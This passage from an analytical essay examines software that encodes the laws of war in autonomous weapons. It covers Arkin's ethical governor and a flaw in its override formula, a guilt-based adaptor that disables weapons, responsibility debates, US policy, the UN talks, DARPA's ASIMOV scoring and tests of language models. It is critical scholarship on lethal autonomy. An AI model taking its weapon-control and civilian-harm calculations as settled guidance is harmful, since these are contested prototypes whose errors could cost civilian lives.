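Armies already quantify expected civilian harm. The US method has five levels. At the first, staff confirm that the target is valid and look for civilian or protected sites nearby. At the next three, they compare the distance to those sites with how far the effects of different weapons reach, and adjust the weapon or the way an aircraft delivers it. If the sites are still within reach of those effects, staff move to the fifth level and estimate casualties from the number of people usually in each type of building by day and by night.

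American commanders can set a casualty threshold for a campaign, and a more senior person has to approve any strike whose estimate exceeds it. The prototype instead uses its table to determine whether an attack may happen at all. Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee restraint. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, strikes that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed approval from the Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld. The New York Times reported that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he approved them all.

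The American method also does not account for unknown civilians passing by, such as people in a taxi. The ICTY committee reviewed such a case from 12 April 1999, when a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia and a passenger train reached the bridge while the bomb was in flight. At least ten people died. Arkin's governor might do better before the bomb is released, but not afterward.

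By 2003 American planners were already using a program nicknamed "Bugsplat" to model the area that a bomb would damage. Blast follows physical laws, so a computer can calculate it faster and more consistently than a person can. Estimating who is inside a building is much harder to automate.

Sources in the 2024 +972 Magazine report on Israel's targeting in Gaza said that a program estimated the number of people in a house from its pre-war residents and the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half the neighbourhood had left, the program counted a house of ten people as five, even if nobody in it had left. The sources also said that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 to kill a senior commander. The army replied that it assessed each strike individually and did not attack when it expected excessive harm.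 If the sources are right, the army used something very like the prototype's table, with numbers in place of "low" and "high".

Better estimates depend on better information about civilians. The Pentagon promised its staff more of this information in a 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, but American newspapers reported in March 2025 that it intended to close the office responsible for the plan. The AI models of 2026 could count people and vehicles in live video just before a strike, which would detect the taxi. Because the video would not show people indoors, the estimate for an apartment building would still depend largely on records of who lives there.

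## Human overrides, changes to the rules and responsibility

People write the governor's rules, and in Arkin's design people can also reverse its decisions. A component called the responsibility advisor briefs the operator before a mission and handles any attempt to override the governor during the flight.

### What the operator accepts

Arkin and colleagues considered two kinds of failure. In one, someone overrides the governor and the robot then does something unethical. In the other, nobody intends harm, but someone writes a constraint badly or applies it wrongly. In both cases, the advisor should make clear who had accepted responsibility for what.

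For each order to use force, the advisor should explain why the attack is militarily necessary, how the robot decides who is a combatant and how it works out a proportionate response. The operator can ask for more detail. The advisor should also retrieve similar past missions with ethicists' verdicts, and the operator must confirm having read them. Only military personnel may take charge of the robot because the group believes civilians have no legal authority to conduct lethal operations.

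The 2009 prototype implemented part of this. It used case studies from the news, each with a summary, the applicable laws and a relevance rating. The operator could also compare missions and rehearse one in simulation before accepting it.

Besides the funeral, the group tested the advisor on a case from a video of an American Apache helicopter. The crew fired on three insurgents laying a roadside bomb, killing two and wounding the third, and then received an instruction to kill the wounded man. The advisor correctly displayed the duties towards prisoners to an operator about to send a drone on a similar mission. But the helicopter crew may well have known the rule already, in which case a reminder before take-off might not have outweighed a direct instruction in the air. The right test is to compare users with and without the advisor, and the group planned experiments to do this.

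The advisor could also become less effective with routine use. An operator on a fiftieth patrol may tick the boxes without reading them, and a name typed on the last screen doesn't prove otherwise.

### Reversing the governor's decision

With overrides included, the formula for permission to fire becomes:

PermissionToFire(S) ⇔ Override(S) XOR (normal condition)

XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two sides is true. The normal condition is the governor's own test of the prohibitions and obligations, and an override reverses its result:

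| Normal condition | Override | Permission to fire | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | No | False | The drone spares a convoy beside a hospital |
| False | Yes | True | Two people release the attack on that convoy |
| True | No | True | The drone may attack a convoy on an open road |
| True | Yes | False | The operator stops that attack |

The procedure for releasing a blocked attack is deliberately slow. Two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, must each enter a code. The advisor first displays every prohibition that the attack would violate, and the operator must acknowledge each one. It also warns the operator if no order requires the attack. Afterwards it notifies higher authorities and sends a record to military lawyers and to "International Authorities". Sending the record to international authorities would be a strong deterrent, but it is hard to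 imagine an army agreeing to report its own possible war crimes to outsiders as they happen.

A single operator can stop an attack without giving a reason, but only if the radio link works and the operator notices the problem in time.

Once people override the governor to release an attack, Arkin's group regards the robot as an extension of the soldier and no longer as autonomous. Those people must accept all responsibility for what follows.

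### How a stop could release the weapon

The formula is flawed because it uses one value for two different commands. "Override" means "do the opposite of the governor's decision", so its effect changes whenever that decision changes.

Suppose the operator stops an attack because a convoy is about to drive past a hospital:

| Moment | Normal condition | Override | Permission to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
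| The convoy is on the open road | True | No | True |
| The operator presses stop | True | Yes | False |
| The convoy reaches the hospital | False | Yes | True |

In the last row, the operator wants the drone to hold fire and the governor would also block the attack, but the formula permits it even though nobody has used a second key. This can happen only if the override stays on from one check to the next, and the published design doesn't specify how long an override lasts.

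Separate signals would solve the problem:

PermissionToFire(S) ⇔ (normal condition OR Release) AND NOT Stop

With this version, a stop can never release a weapon, but a release would still be too broad. If two officers release an attack on soldiers in a cemetery and the soldiers then walk over to a hospital, permission stays true. Elsewhere in their paper, Arkin and colleagues describe a better method, in which the operator removes individual constraints, so removing the cultural-property rule would leave the hospital rule in force.

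### Whether a prohibition that people can lift is absolute

The robot cannot lift its prohibitions, but they are not absolute for the people in charge of it. Arkin's group took this division from Walzer, who describes four ways of treating the laws of war in a crisis. People may ignore the laws because breaking them seems useful, let them erode because the cause feels urgent, obey them whatever happens, or override them only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". The group holds that the robot should always obey, but would potentially allow human commanders to override the laws in such a catastrophe.

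Walzer holds that the victims' rights "are still standing at the very moment they are overridden". A commander who bombs the hospital to prevent a catastrophe therefore breaks a rule that still applies, wrongs the patients and has to bear the guilt.

The law allows less than Walzer does, because the treaties contain no general exception for catastrophes. An unlawful attack on a hospital remains unlawful even after two officers have entered their codes. The software can check who the officers are, but it cannot distinguish a catastrophe from an ordinary setback or judge whether the officers' reason is good enough.

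A more convincing use for the release is to override the governor when a rule is stricter than the law. The cultural-property rule, for example, blocks an attack on a mortar crew in a monastery even when the law would permit it. The design uses the same procedure for this case as for bombing a working hospital, although an army could reasonably refuse any release that a lawyer has not agreed to.

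Arkin and colleagues do not recommend releases in general, and they suggest that "it may be wise to omit" the function altogether, so that the system can err only by not firing. Omitting it seems better, because an army with a lawful reason to attack the mortar crew can usually send a human pilot, and tired or angry officers would have one less way to break the law.

### The ethical adaptor

The ethical adaptor tightens the robot's limits after something has gone wrong, whereas a release loosens them. In *An ethical adaptor*, Arkin and Ulam (2009) presented a prototype that uses a number called "guilt". The group does not claim the robot feels anything. It chose guilt over shame because people who feel guilty condemn a particular act, which they can then avoid repeating, rather than their whole self.

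After each attack, the robot estimates the harm it has done, using its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and other intelligence. If the harm exceeds the governor's earlier estimate by more than a set margin, the robot's guilt level goes up. Criticism from an operator can also raise it.

Arkin and colleagues adapted their formula from a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty:

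Guilt = a × (β − θ)

β = σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄ + τ

Here β is the guilt-inducing power of the situation. Each of its four components is multiplied by a weight σ, and τ comes from the operator's input. The threshold θ is set for each robot before the mission. The factor a is 1 for missions of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

The group tested the adaptor on a simulated helicopter drone with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. In the first kill zone, the drone dropped a bomb on an enemy unit and expected no harm to civilians. Ground forces then found two dead noncombatants, and the drone detected a badly damaged civilian building. The adaptor calculated:

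| Component | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target justified | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what the target justified | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Total | | | 77 |

The last two components measure how far off the estimate was, rather than counting people or buildings. The drone predicted no damage but caused a "low" level, an error of one step. The mission was of medium importance, so guilt was 0.75 × 77 = 57.75. The published calculation leaves out θ and τ, which amounts to setting both to zero.

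Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest. With guilt at 57.75, the adaptor disabled the bombs, so the drone used missiles in the second kill zone. The missiles killed more noncombatants than predicted, and guilt reached its maximum of 100. The adaptor then disabled every weapon until a review after the mission or an override by the operator, but the drone could still fly reconnaissance.

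The mechanism worked as designed, but the test also shows its main weakness. The smaller weapon killed civilians again, which would not have happened if the first mistake had disabled every weapon. If a drone misjudges the harm because its map leaves out some houses, it can make the same mistake with a smaller warhead.

The group describes the weights as arbitrary placeholders, so there is little point in criticising the exact numbers. The formula's structure is more worrying, because it mainly measures how unexpected the deaths were. If the governor had predicted the two deaths and accepted them as within the limit, they would have added at most 1.5 to the drone's guilt. At that rate, the drone could kill 133 civilians in accepted attacks before reaching the maximum. The factor a also counts military importance again, after the governor has already used it to decide how much harm to accept.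 The same bomb would have produced a guilt value of 77 on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance.

The infinite weight for friendly casualties can cause a programming error. Zero times infinity is undefined, and standard computer arithmetic returns "not a number". Any test of whether that result exceeds a threshold returns false, so a program that doesn't handle this case would never disable a weapon. The prototype must have handled it separately, since it computed a value of 57.75.

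The adaptor also depends on somebody finding the victims. In the simulation, friendly troops were nearby to count the dead. If the drone attacked a town with no such troops nearby, it might never receive a report that it had killed anyone.

Guilt cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. The demonstration included such an override, so an operator can rearm a drone that has just killed civilians in two attacks. Arkin's group would require the operator to accept responsibility explicitly and submit to an external review. The group also planned to have the review after a mission add new prohibitions to the robot's memory, but had not implemented this.

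A simpler rule might work better. It would forbid the robot to fire again after any unexpected civilian death until people have found out why it happened. This rule would be easier to explain to an operator than a weighted sum, and it would have prevented the second set of deaths in the simulation. The graded version, however, keeps the robot useful for longer, which an army would value.

### What people thought in 2007

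*Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, by Moshkina and Arkin, describes the project's online opinion survey in detail. The survey received 517 responses, 430 of them complete enough to use. Of these respondents, 54 percent had experience in robotics research, 30 percent in the military and 16 percent in policymaking, with some overlap. The remaining 27 percent counted as the general public. Only 11 percent of the participants were women.

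The respondents became less comfortable as control moved from people to machines, especially where the job involved civilians:

| Share who found the use acceptable | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all roles | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| Reconnaissance | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Crowd control | 78% | 54% | 30% |

Of the respondents, 66 percent wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 59 percent supported a robot's right to refuse unethical orders. Arkin interpreted the support for refusal as a sign that ethical behaviour might matter more to people than human control. If so, his own design only partly satisfies them, because two officers can overrule the robot's refusal. The group chose guilt as the emotion for its design, but fewer respondents thought guilt would benefit a military robot (49 percent) than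 thought sympathy would (59 percent).

None of these figures describes the general public well. Moshkina and Arkin recruited participants through robotics conferences and newsletters, online groups, press articles and Arkin's talks. They also wrote to 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon and got 13 replies. They acknowledge that the participants selected themselves, and they ran statistical tests only on the roboticists' answers. Many of the people who didn't finish the survey stopped at the first questions about lethal roles, apparently because the subject made them uncomfortable, so the survey may overstate how acceptable people found armed robots.

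The survey also left open which orders a robot should refuse. Armies disagree even about which orders human soldiers may refuse. According to Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, an American soldier may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, whereas German practice requires orders to respect human dignity and serve an official purpose. They propose that a future AI should reject even a lawful order if the commander's motive is evidently revenge or self-preservation. Arkin's governor takes no account of motives, so it would block an attack near a monument and permit one on a convoy in open country whether the officer was calm or vengeful.

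### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in his article *Killer Robots*, argued that using fully autonomous weapons is unethical because nobody can fairly take the blame for what they do. A just war requires that someone be responsible for any war crime. Suppose a robot decides by itself to kill soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow considers three candidates:

- **The programmers.** They may have warned the army that the robot could make such mistakes. The more autonomous it is, the less its choices follow from what they wrote.
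- **The commander.** The commander sent the robot out but did not choose its victims. If its orders did not determine its choice, blaming the commander for that choice is unfair.
- **The robot.** It cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense.

He compares such robots to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control fully but understand too little to bear the blame themselves.

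Arkin and colleagues reply that armies already use weapons that kill with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun, and that few people consider these unethical. They add that a robot with stored rules is more predictable than Sparrow assumes. Finally, the responsibility advisor makes people accept responsibility in advance, so it is clear whom to blame. In their view this makes the problem "solvable", though they write that expecting the advisor to settle every case would be naive.

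The comparison with existing weapons is only moderately helpful, because a person chooses a cruise missile's target. Giving the robot good rules does not answer Sparrow's objection either. He accepted that robots might one day distinguish war crimes from legitimate force, but his objection concerns what happens when one still commits a crime.

Predictability is the more important part of the reply. Matthias argued in 2004 that operators cannot fairly be held responsible for a machine that learns, because they cannot predict what it will do. Arkin's group accepted the point and kept this kind of machine learning out of the ethical components. People can read every constraint before the flight, so they can fairly be held responsible for an attack that follows from one. But the robot also has to identify its targets, and modern recognition software learns from data. If it mistakes a farmer for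 a fighter, the constraints the operator read will not explain the mistake.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether people can be responsible for a risk when they could not predict the particular result. In ordinary life they often can. A company that sends out trucks with brakes that fail once in a thousand trips is to blame for a crash, even though nobody could predict which truck would crash. Likewise, a commander who knows that a robot misidentifies one target in twenty, and sends it into a town anyway, is responsible for the farmer's death. This is a good answer to Sparrow only if the commander knows the error rate. The advisor's explanations cover how the robot identifies combatants, but not how often it is wrong. Adding the error rate would do more to make the assignment of responsibility fair than adding another box to tick.

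An accident could still happen without anyone being to blame, for instance if everyone tested the robot properly and it failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. Human soldiers also kill civilians through honest mistakes, without anyone committing a crime. Sparrow's requirement, applied strictly, might rule out many ordinary weapons too.

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the End of Just War*, Cordero (2018), a US Air Force major and former Predator drone instructor pilot, agrees with Sparrow that nobody can hold a machine to account. Unlike Sparrow, he concludes that the moral obligations stay with people, because they still make the key decisions about whether to field such a weapon and how to use it.

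### Whom the law binds

The laws of war bind states, armed groups and individual people. A robot is a weapon, so it has no legal duties. The Pentagon's law of war manual states this about the rules on attacks. In 2019, the parties to a UN weapons convention likewise adopted guiding principles stating that accountability cannot pass to machines.

An "obligation" stored in a robot's memory is only a setting. The robot has not disobeyed an order in the legal sense if it fails to attack a convoy that its memory requires it to attack. If it attacks a hospital, the state that sent it and the people who planned the attack may have broken the law.

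Arkin's group sometimes blurs this distinction. It writes that a robot has an "unequivocal" right, and even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order. It also discusses whether a robot could meet two conditions from the Nuremberg trials for a soldier who pleads superior orders. The soldier must have believed that the act was permissible and that no other course was morally reasonable. The group thinks a robot could easily satisfy both conditions because people can inspect its stored beliefs, and it concludes that responsibility then returns to those who designed, deployed and commanded the robot. The group is right that these people are responsible, but they were responsible all along.

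The governor's permission is not legal permission, though an operator might treat it as such. The duty to take precautions under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I falls on the people who plan or decide on an attack, and a true value in the robot's memory does not relieve them of it. If the operator can see children on an abandoned tank and has time to stop the attack, the governor's permission is no defence. The operator's signature does not clear everyone else of responsibility either. Under Article 91, a state that is party to the Protocol is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces.

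### American policy and weapons reviews

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. The January 2023 edition requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. A drone with Arkin's governor could comply if people understood it well enough and set suitable limits on where, when and against what it could fire.

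Under that edition, senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, including certain supervised defences against incoming missiles, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. The directive also calls for new testing when the system changes. In Arkin's design, any edit to the laws of war in long-term memory should trigger this testing. Mission orders are harder to test, since staff may load them an hour before take-off. Testers would have to try out the kinds of orders commanders are likely to give, then forbid the others.

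Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A reviewer would need to examine more than the governor's code, because the robot's conduct depends mostly on the constraints, the certainty thresholds and the table of acceptable harm. Changing the table alone could make a lawful system unlawful.

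American policy was under pressure in 2026. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued that the department should update its definitions because people disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" means. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a memo two months later set near-term deadlines for firming up the proposal. A command created to use such weapons may well want quicker reviews.

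### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Midway through it, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The conference still did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final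 report.

The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*, 2026). Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, fairly called the result minimal. As of December 2026, the convention has no specific rules on autonomous weapons, and the general laws of war apply to them as to any other weapon.

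If states do agree on a binding text, better constraints might not be enough to make a robot like Arkin's lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, and allow others only under limits on their targets, area, duration and surroundings. The drone in the funeral simulation would be illegal under that proposal, however carefully it checked for cemeteries, because its targets included groups of soldiers. The attack on the convoy would also be illegal, because the proposal would keep such weapons away from places where there are civilians, and there were people in the taxi.

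## Other systems that encode rules of war, from 2006 to 2026

Arkin's governor checks an attack after the robot has proposed to fire. Some researchers instead want a mathematical proof before every action, while others have people approve the whole mission before launch. Since 2024 the Pentagon's research agency has also paid for ways to grade a finished weapon. A system built on a language model might not store the rules as separate records.

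### A proof for every action

The governor blocks an attack if it finds a prohibition that the attack violates. Bringsjord and colleagues, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, wanted the robot to act only if it found a proof that the action was permitted. Their robot would also have to carry out every action that its code makes obligatory, whereas the governor never starts an attack by itself.

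People choose an ethical code and write it in a deontic logic. They add general facts about time, events and actions, and particular facts such as the floor plan of the building. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, then derives what follows from the code and these facts.

The group's example is an intensive care ward with two robots. Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support and could switch it off so that the patient's organs save five other people. Robot 2 looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. In the best outcome, the life support stays on and the painkiller arrives on time. The group asked whether each of four codes guarantees that outcome:

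| Code | What it requires | Does it guarantee the best outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| J | Robot 1 switches off the life support | No |
| J* | The same, and robot 2 delays the painkiller | No |
| O | Robot 2 does not delay the painkiller | No |
| O* | The same, and robot 1 leaves the life support on | Yes |

In the proof for O*, the group assumes that the robots fulfil their obligations. Under O*, robot 1 ought to leave the life support on and robot 2 ought to give the painkiller on time, so both do. Together these actions make up the best outcome.

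Code O contains nothing harmful, but it has no rule for robot 1. That robot may well leave the life support on, but nobody can prove that it will. The answer is therefore "no" both for a code that requires a killing and for one that fails to forbid it. Before a mission, military staff could use the same kind of query to check whether the stored rules guarantee that the drone attacks no hospital. If someone had left out the hospital rule, the prover would find no guarantee. The governor examines attacks only one at a time, so it would not reveal the gap until too late.

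Bringsjord's group prefers proof to testing because a program can pass a thousand tests and fail the next one. That is an advantage, but a proof that starts from wrong information can reach a wrong conclusion. For example, a robot that mistakes one patient for another can prove that a fatal injection is permitted.

Speed is the obvious difficulty. The group estimated that the code, the general facts and the local facts would total at most about four million formulas, and argued that provers could already search sets of that size fast enough. But the time a proof takes also depends on how hard it is, and the group itself expected proofs in such expressive logics to be slow.

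A slow prover is at least safe in a weapon, since the robot does not shoot without a proof. It is worse for duties with a deadline, such as warning a village before an attack. When the prover cannot settle a question, the robot is supposed to stop and consult people. That is reasonable in a hospital, but it may be impossible for a drone if the enemy is jamming its radio link.

*Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, a lecture by Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), presents a later design from the same laboratory that tries to save time by reasoning in layers. A fast, shallow check decides whether a situation needs ethical reasoning. If it does, the system looks for a similar case it has already decided, and starts a slow proof only if that fails. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work.

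The layers make sense for a robot that spends most of its day opening doors. But the design depends on the crudest layer detecting that a situation is serious, and that layer may not classify a farmer digging beside a road as serious. The governor is more cautious here because it applies the same tests to every proposed use of lethal force.

The project also studied akrasia, the philosophers' word for acting against one's own better judgement. In a robot this would be an engineering fault, in which the software lets a goal override a conflicting obligation that is part of the robot's knowledge. The group demonstrated such a conflict on two real robots, using principles from just war theory as the rules at risk. A separate governor protects fairly well against this fault, provided that no command can reach the weapon by another route.

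### Missions that people approve before launch

Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) at the US Naval Postgraduate School in California took a more modest approach in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*. They think robots can be useful without human-like judgement, and that a robot should receive orders that people can read, test and sign.

Their software for unmanned submarines is organized like the crew of a manned one. The lowest level steers and maintains depth, as junior sailors do. The middle level, like the officers on watch, runs tasks such as searching an area and keeps track of the surroundings. The top level, like the captain, chooses the next goal. It uses no numbers or map, and receives from the level below only whether the current goal has succeeded, has failed, or cannot be pursued further without violating an ethical constraint.

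A mission is therefore a finite state machine, a list of goals with a fixed next step for each result. In the group's example, a robot is following an enemy submarine when the submarine escapes into a marine preserve that the robot may not enter. The robot then either returns to base or refers the decision to its commanders.

Because the plan is finite, people can test every path through it. If a mission has five goals, each goal can end in three ways, and no goal repeats, there are at most 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 paths. The group has people work through the orders in a form a human can carry out before specialists translate them for the robot. A senior mission specialist then approves them and accepts legal responsibility for any errors.

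This gives responsibility a firmer basis than the typed name in Arkin's prototype, since the person who signs can first review every branch of the plan. However, the test doesn't cover how well the robot interprets what it meets at sea. The middle level has to detect that a constraint is about to be violated, and if it mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, the robot will follow a path that everyone approved. Brutzman and colleagues write that any drone can be "programmed straightforwardly" never to target civilians, but they set aside most of the difficulty, which is recognising civilians.

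They have more reason for this than most, because few civilians are under water. Charts show most of the structures on the seabed, and trawlers are easy to locate. This is about the most favourable setting available for Arkin's bounded morality. But radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a robot that needs to consult its commanders may have to surface and lose the submarine it was following.

Brutzman and colleagues contrast their method with a project, recognisably Arkin's, that they say needs advanced artificial intelligence and makes the robot itself morally responsible. This description is unfair to Arkin's governor, which uses simple propositional logic and leaves responsibility with people. In practice, Arkin's rules apply to any target the robot meets, whereas the Navy group's constraints are attached to the steps of a mission that somebody has written out.

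The group later worked on validating missions by machine. A 2018 article in the IEEE Journal of Oceanic Engineering described the method more fully, and the group then developed a "Mission Execution Ontology", a formal vocabulary for describing missions. General-purpose reasoning software can use it to check a mission file for gaps and contradictions, such as a goal with no next step, before people review the orders. This should catch clerical errors, but the reviewers still have to decide whether the order is lawful.

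*Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) takes a similar approach. A "legal interlock" denies any engagement outside the mission plan, and a log records who authorised each engagement and under which instrument. The commander and the legal officer remain responsible for judging distinction and proportionality. If the system loses contact, it continues under the last rules it received, but only within the limits of validity set by those rules. These limits would fill one of the more dangerous gaps in Arkin's design, because his constraint record has no expiry date.

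### Agents whose choices a program has verified

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues, who are British and Norwegian-based computer scientists, asked instead how anyone can be sure that a machine's program follows the ethical ranking engineers have given it, assuming the ranking is right. Their main paper, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), deals with civilian aircraft, though the method would work for weapons.

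The machine's decisions come from a software agent, a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. People give it a list of ethical principles ranked by seriousness. When none of its ordinary plans works, the agent compares the remaining options by the principles each would violate. It chooses the option whose worst violation is least serious, and breaks ties by the number of violations.

In one of the group's cases, the brakes of an unmanned aircraft fail as it lines up on a runway. Suppose it can steer only into some airport lights, a group of ground staff or an aircraft with people on board. Every option does damage, so a rule that forbade damage would not help the agent choose. If its rules rank people above equipment, the agent steers into the lights.

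The group then used model checking, in which a program explores every state a system can reach and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. The property was that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available, to the best of its beliefs. The check covers every combination of inputs in the model, including ones no tester would have thought of. But each additional true-or-false input can double the number of combinations, so 20 inputs can give about a million. Engineers therefore usually verify the small program that makes the decisions and leave out the cameras and image recognition, which is why the result includes the phrase "to the best of its beliefs". If the agent mistakes the ground staff for traffic cones, it will choose wrongly and still satisfy the property.

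An armed robot needs the ranking less than an aircraft does, because the robot can nearly always hold fire. A ranking becomes useful once the robot also has duties to act, such as defending a patrol.

Model checking would be useful immediately, and of all the methods in this section it would improve the governor most for the least effort. The governor's logic is small enough to verify against properties such as "a stop command never leads to permission to fire". A model checker would probably have found the flaw in Arkin's override formula that lets a stop command release the weapon. It could also show whether the weapon can fire when the rule interpreter has crashed.

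### Grading a weapon

A buyer who cannot inspect a weapon's software may prefer to measure what the weapon does. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV, which tries to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to deal with it. The programme does not build weapons or the algorithms that control them. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

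One contract went to Lockheed Martin, whose researchers worked with Arkin and his former student Alan Wagner. The paper by Arkin and colleagues is undated, but its contract number is from the US fiscal year 2025, so the paper can't be older than October 2024, when that fiscal year began.

The group starts with the claim that a weapon acts ethically. Nobody can prove this directly, so the group divides it into five claims, one for each of the Pentagon's principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It keeps dividing until it reaches claims that a test can settle. In an invented example, "the drone is reliable" might lead to "the drone detects vehicles near its target" and finally to "the drone detected the taxi in this run". The result is a knowledge graph, a network of claims in which the evidence at the bottom supports the claims above it.

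For each of the five principles, the weapon receives a number and sometimes a letter:

| Part of the score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The proposed use is illegal |
| 1 | The weapon meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it |
| Above 1 | The weapon does better than the minimum, by some percentage |
| A | It tries to reduce civilian harm beyond what the law requires (double intention) |
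| B | It takes honour into account |
| C | "Jus ad Bellum assurance" |
| D | It can reason about context to help with difficult choices |

The letter C looks like a mistake, because *jus ad bellum* concerns whether a war is just, which a drone cannot assess. Earlier in the paper, the group instead discusses the aftermath of war and how an attack may create future enemies.

A more serious problem is the use of numbers to measure lawfulness. A lawyer can say that an attack is lawful or unlawful, but it is unclear what would make a weapon 20 percent more lawful than the minimum. The group also doesn't explain how to score a weapon that behaves lawfully in 99 simulated runs and bombs a hospital in the hundredth. An average score would hide the bombing, while giving a weapon zero for any violation would probably fail every weapon, given enough runs.

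The group reuses the 2009 scene of the convoy and the taxi as its test case. Software would generate many variants of the scene instead of using one scripted version. The score would depend on how difficult the scene is, what is promised in the weapon's design documents and how the weapon behaves in simulation. Such a test could supply the error rate that the 2009 work lacked, but the paper describes a method and reports no scores.

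*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reports numerical test results. The paper doesn't mention ASIMOV, but DARPA funded it, several of its authors work for the ASIMOV contractor Kitware, and it uses the same five principles and "readiness levels" as ASIMOV. The group tested a simulated quadcopter that searches for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and marks it as a target. They ran it in 215 set-ups that varied factors such as the number of civilians and how close they were.

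The drone distinguished civilians from enemies well and usually completed its mission, but it often failed to hold back from marking targets close to bystanders, even in the easy set-ups. The group concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be.

This result is useful for judging the governor. The drone could recognise bystanders, but the group's listed conditions for engaging a target concern only how sure the drone is of what it has seen. A single stored prohibition, "do not mark a target near a civilian", would address this failure. An army would want to find this kind of gap in a simulator.

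The scoring itself needs care. Each test has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and the drone's score is the difficulty of the easiest test that it passed. A separate "confidence" figure gives the share of tests passed. The group's own worked example shows what can happen:

| | Test of difficulty 30 | Test of difficulty 50 | Test of difficulty 80 | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Passed | Passed | Passed | 30 | 100% |
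| Run 2 | Failed | Passed | Passed | 50 | 67% |

The drone did worse in run 2 but got a higher readiness score. Diller and colleagues deliberately report readiness and confidence separately, so a careful reader will notice the drop in confidence, but a general who sees only "readiness level 50" will miss it.

In ASIMOV, DARPA also counts obedience as part of ethics. The programme's page, *ASIMOV*, calls adherence to the commander's intent "a key facet" of the programme. Arkin's governor puts every prohibition above every order, and a good ethics score should do the same so that a weapon can't make up for unlawful attacks by being very obedient. Keller reports in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that the programme was to last 24 months in two phases, so it should be ending about now. DARPA has not yet announced a benchmark that weapons must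 pass.

### Do language models apply the laws of war?

Language models can recite the laws of war, and armies use the models to help with planning. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude during the January 2026 raid on the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Several groups have tested how well language models follow these laws, and the results depend heavily on the kind of test.

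Language models do well when a request is plainly illegal. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) asked eight models for help with violations of the laws of war, and most refused. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that the study used 322 prompts and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was best at explaining its refusals, gave a reasoned refusal 80 percent of the time.

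Language models also score well on tests of these rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 519 multiple-choice questions based on American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, got 95.4 percent right, and the worst, Mistral 7B, got 81.1 percent. No model refused to answer more than 1.7 percent of the questions.

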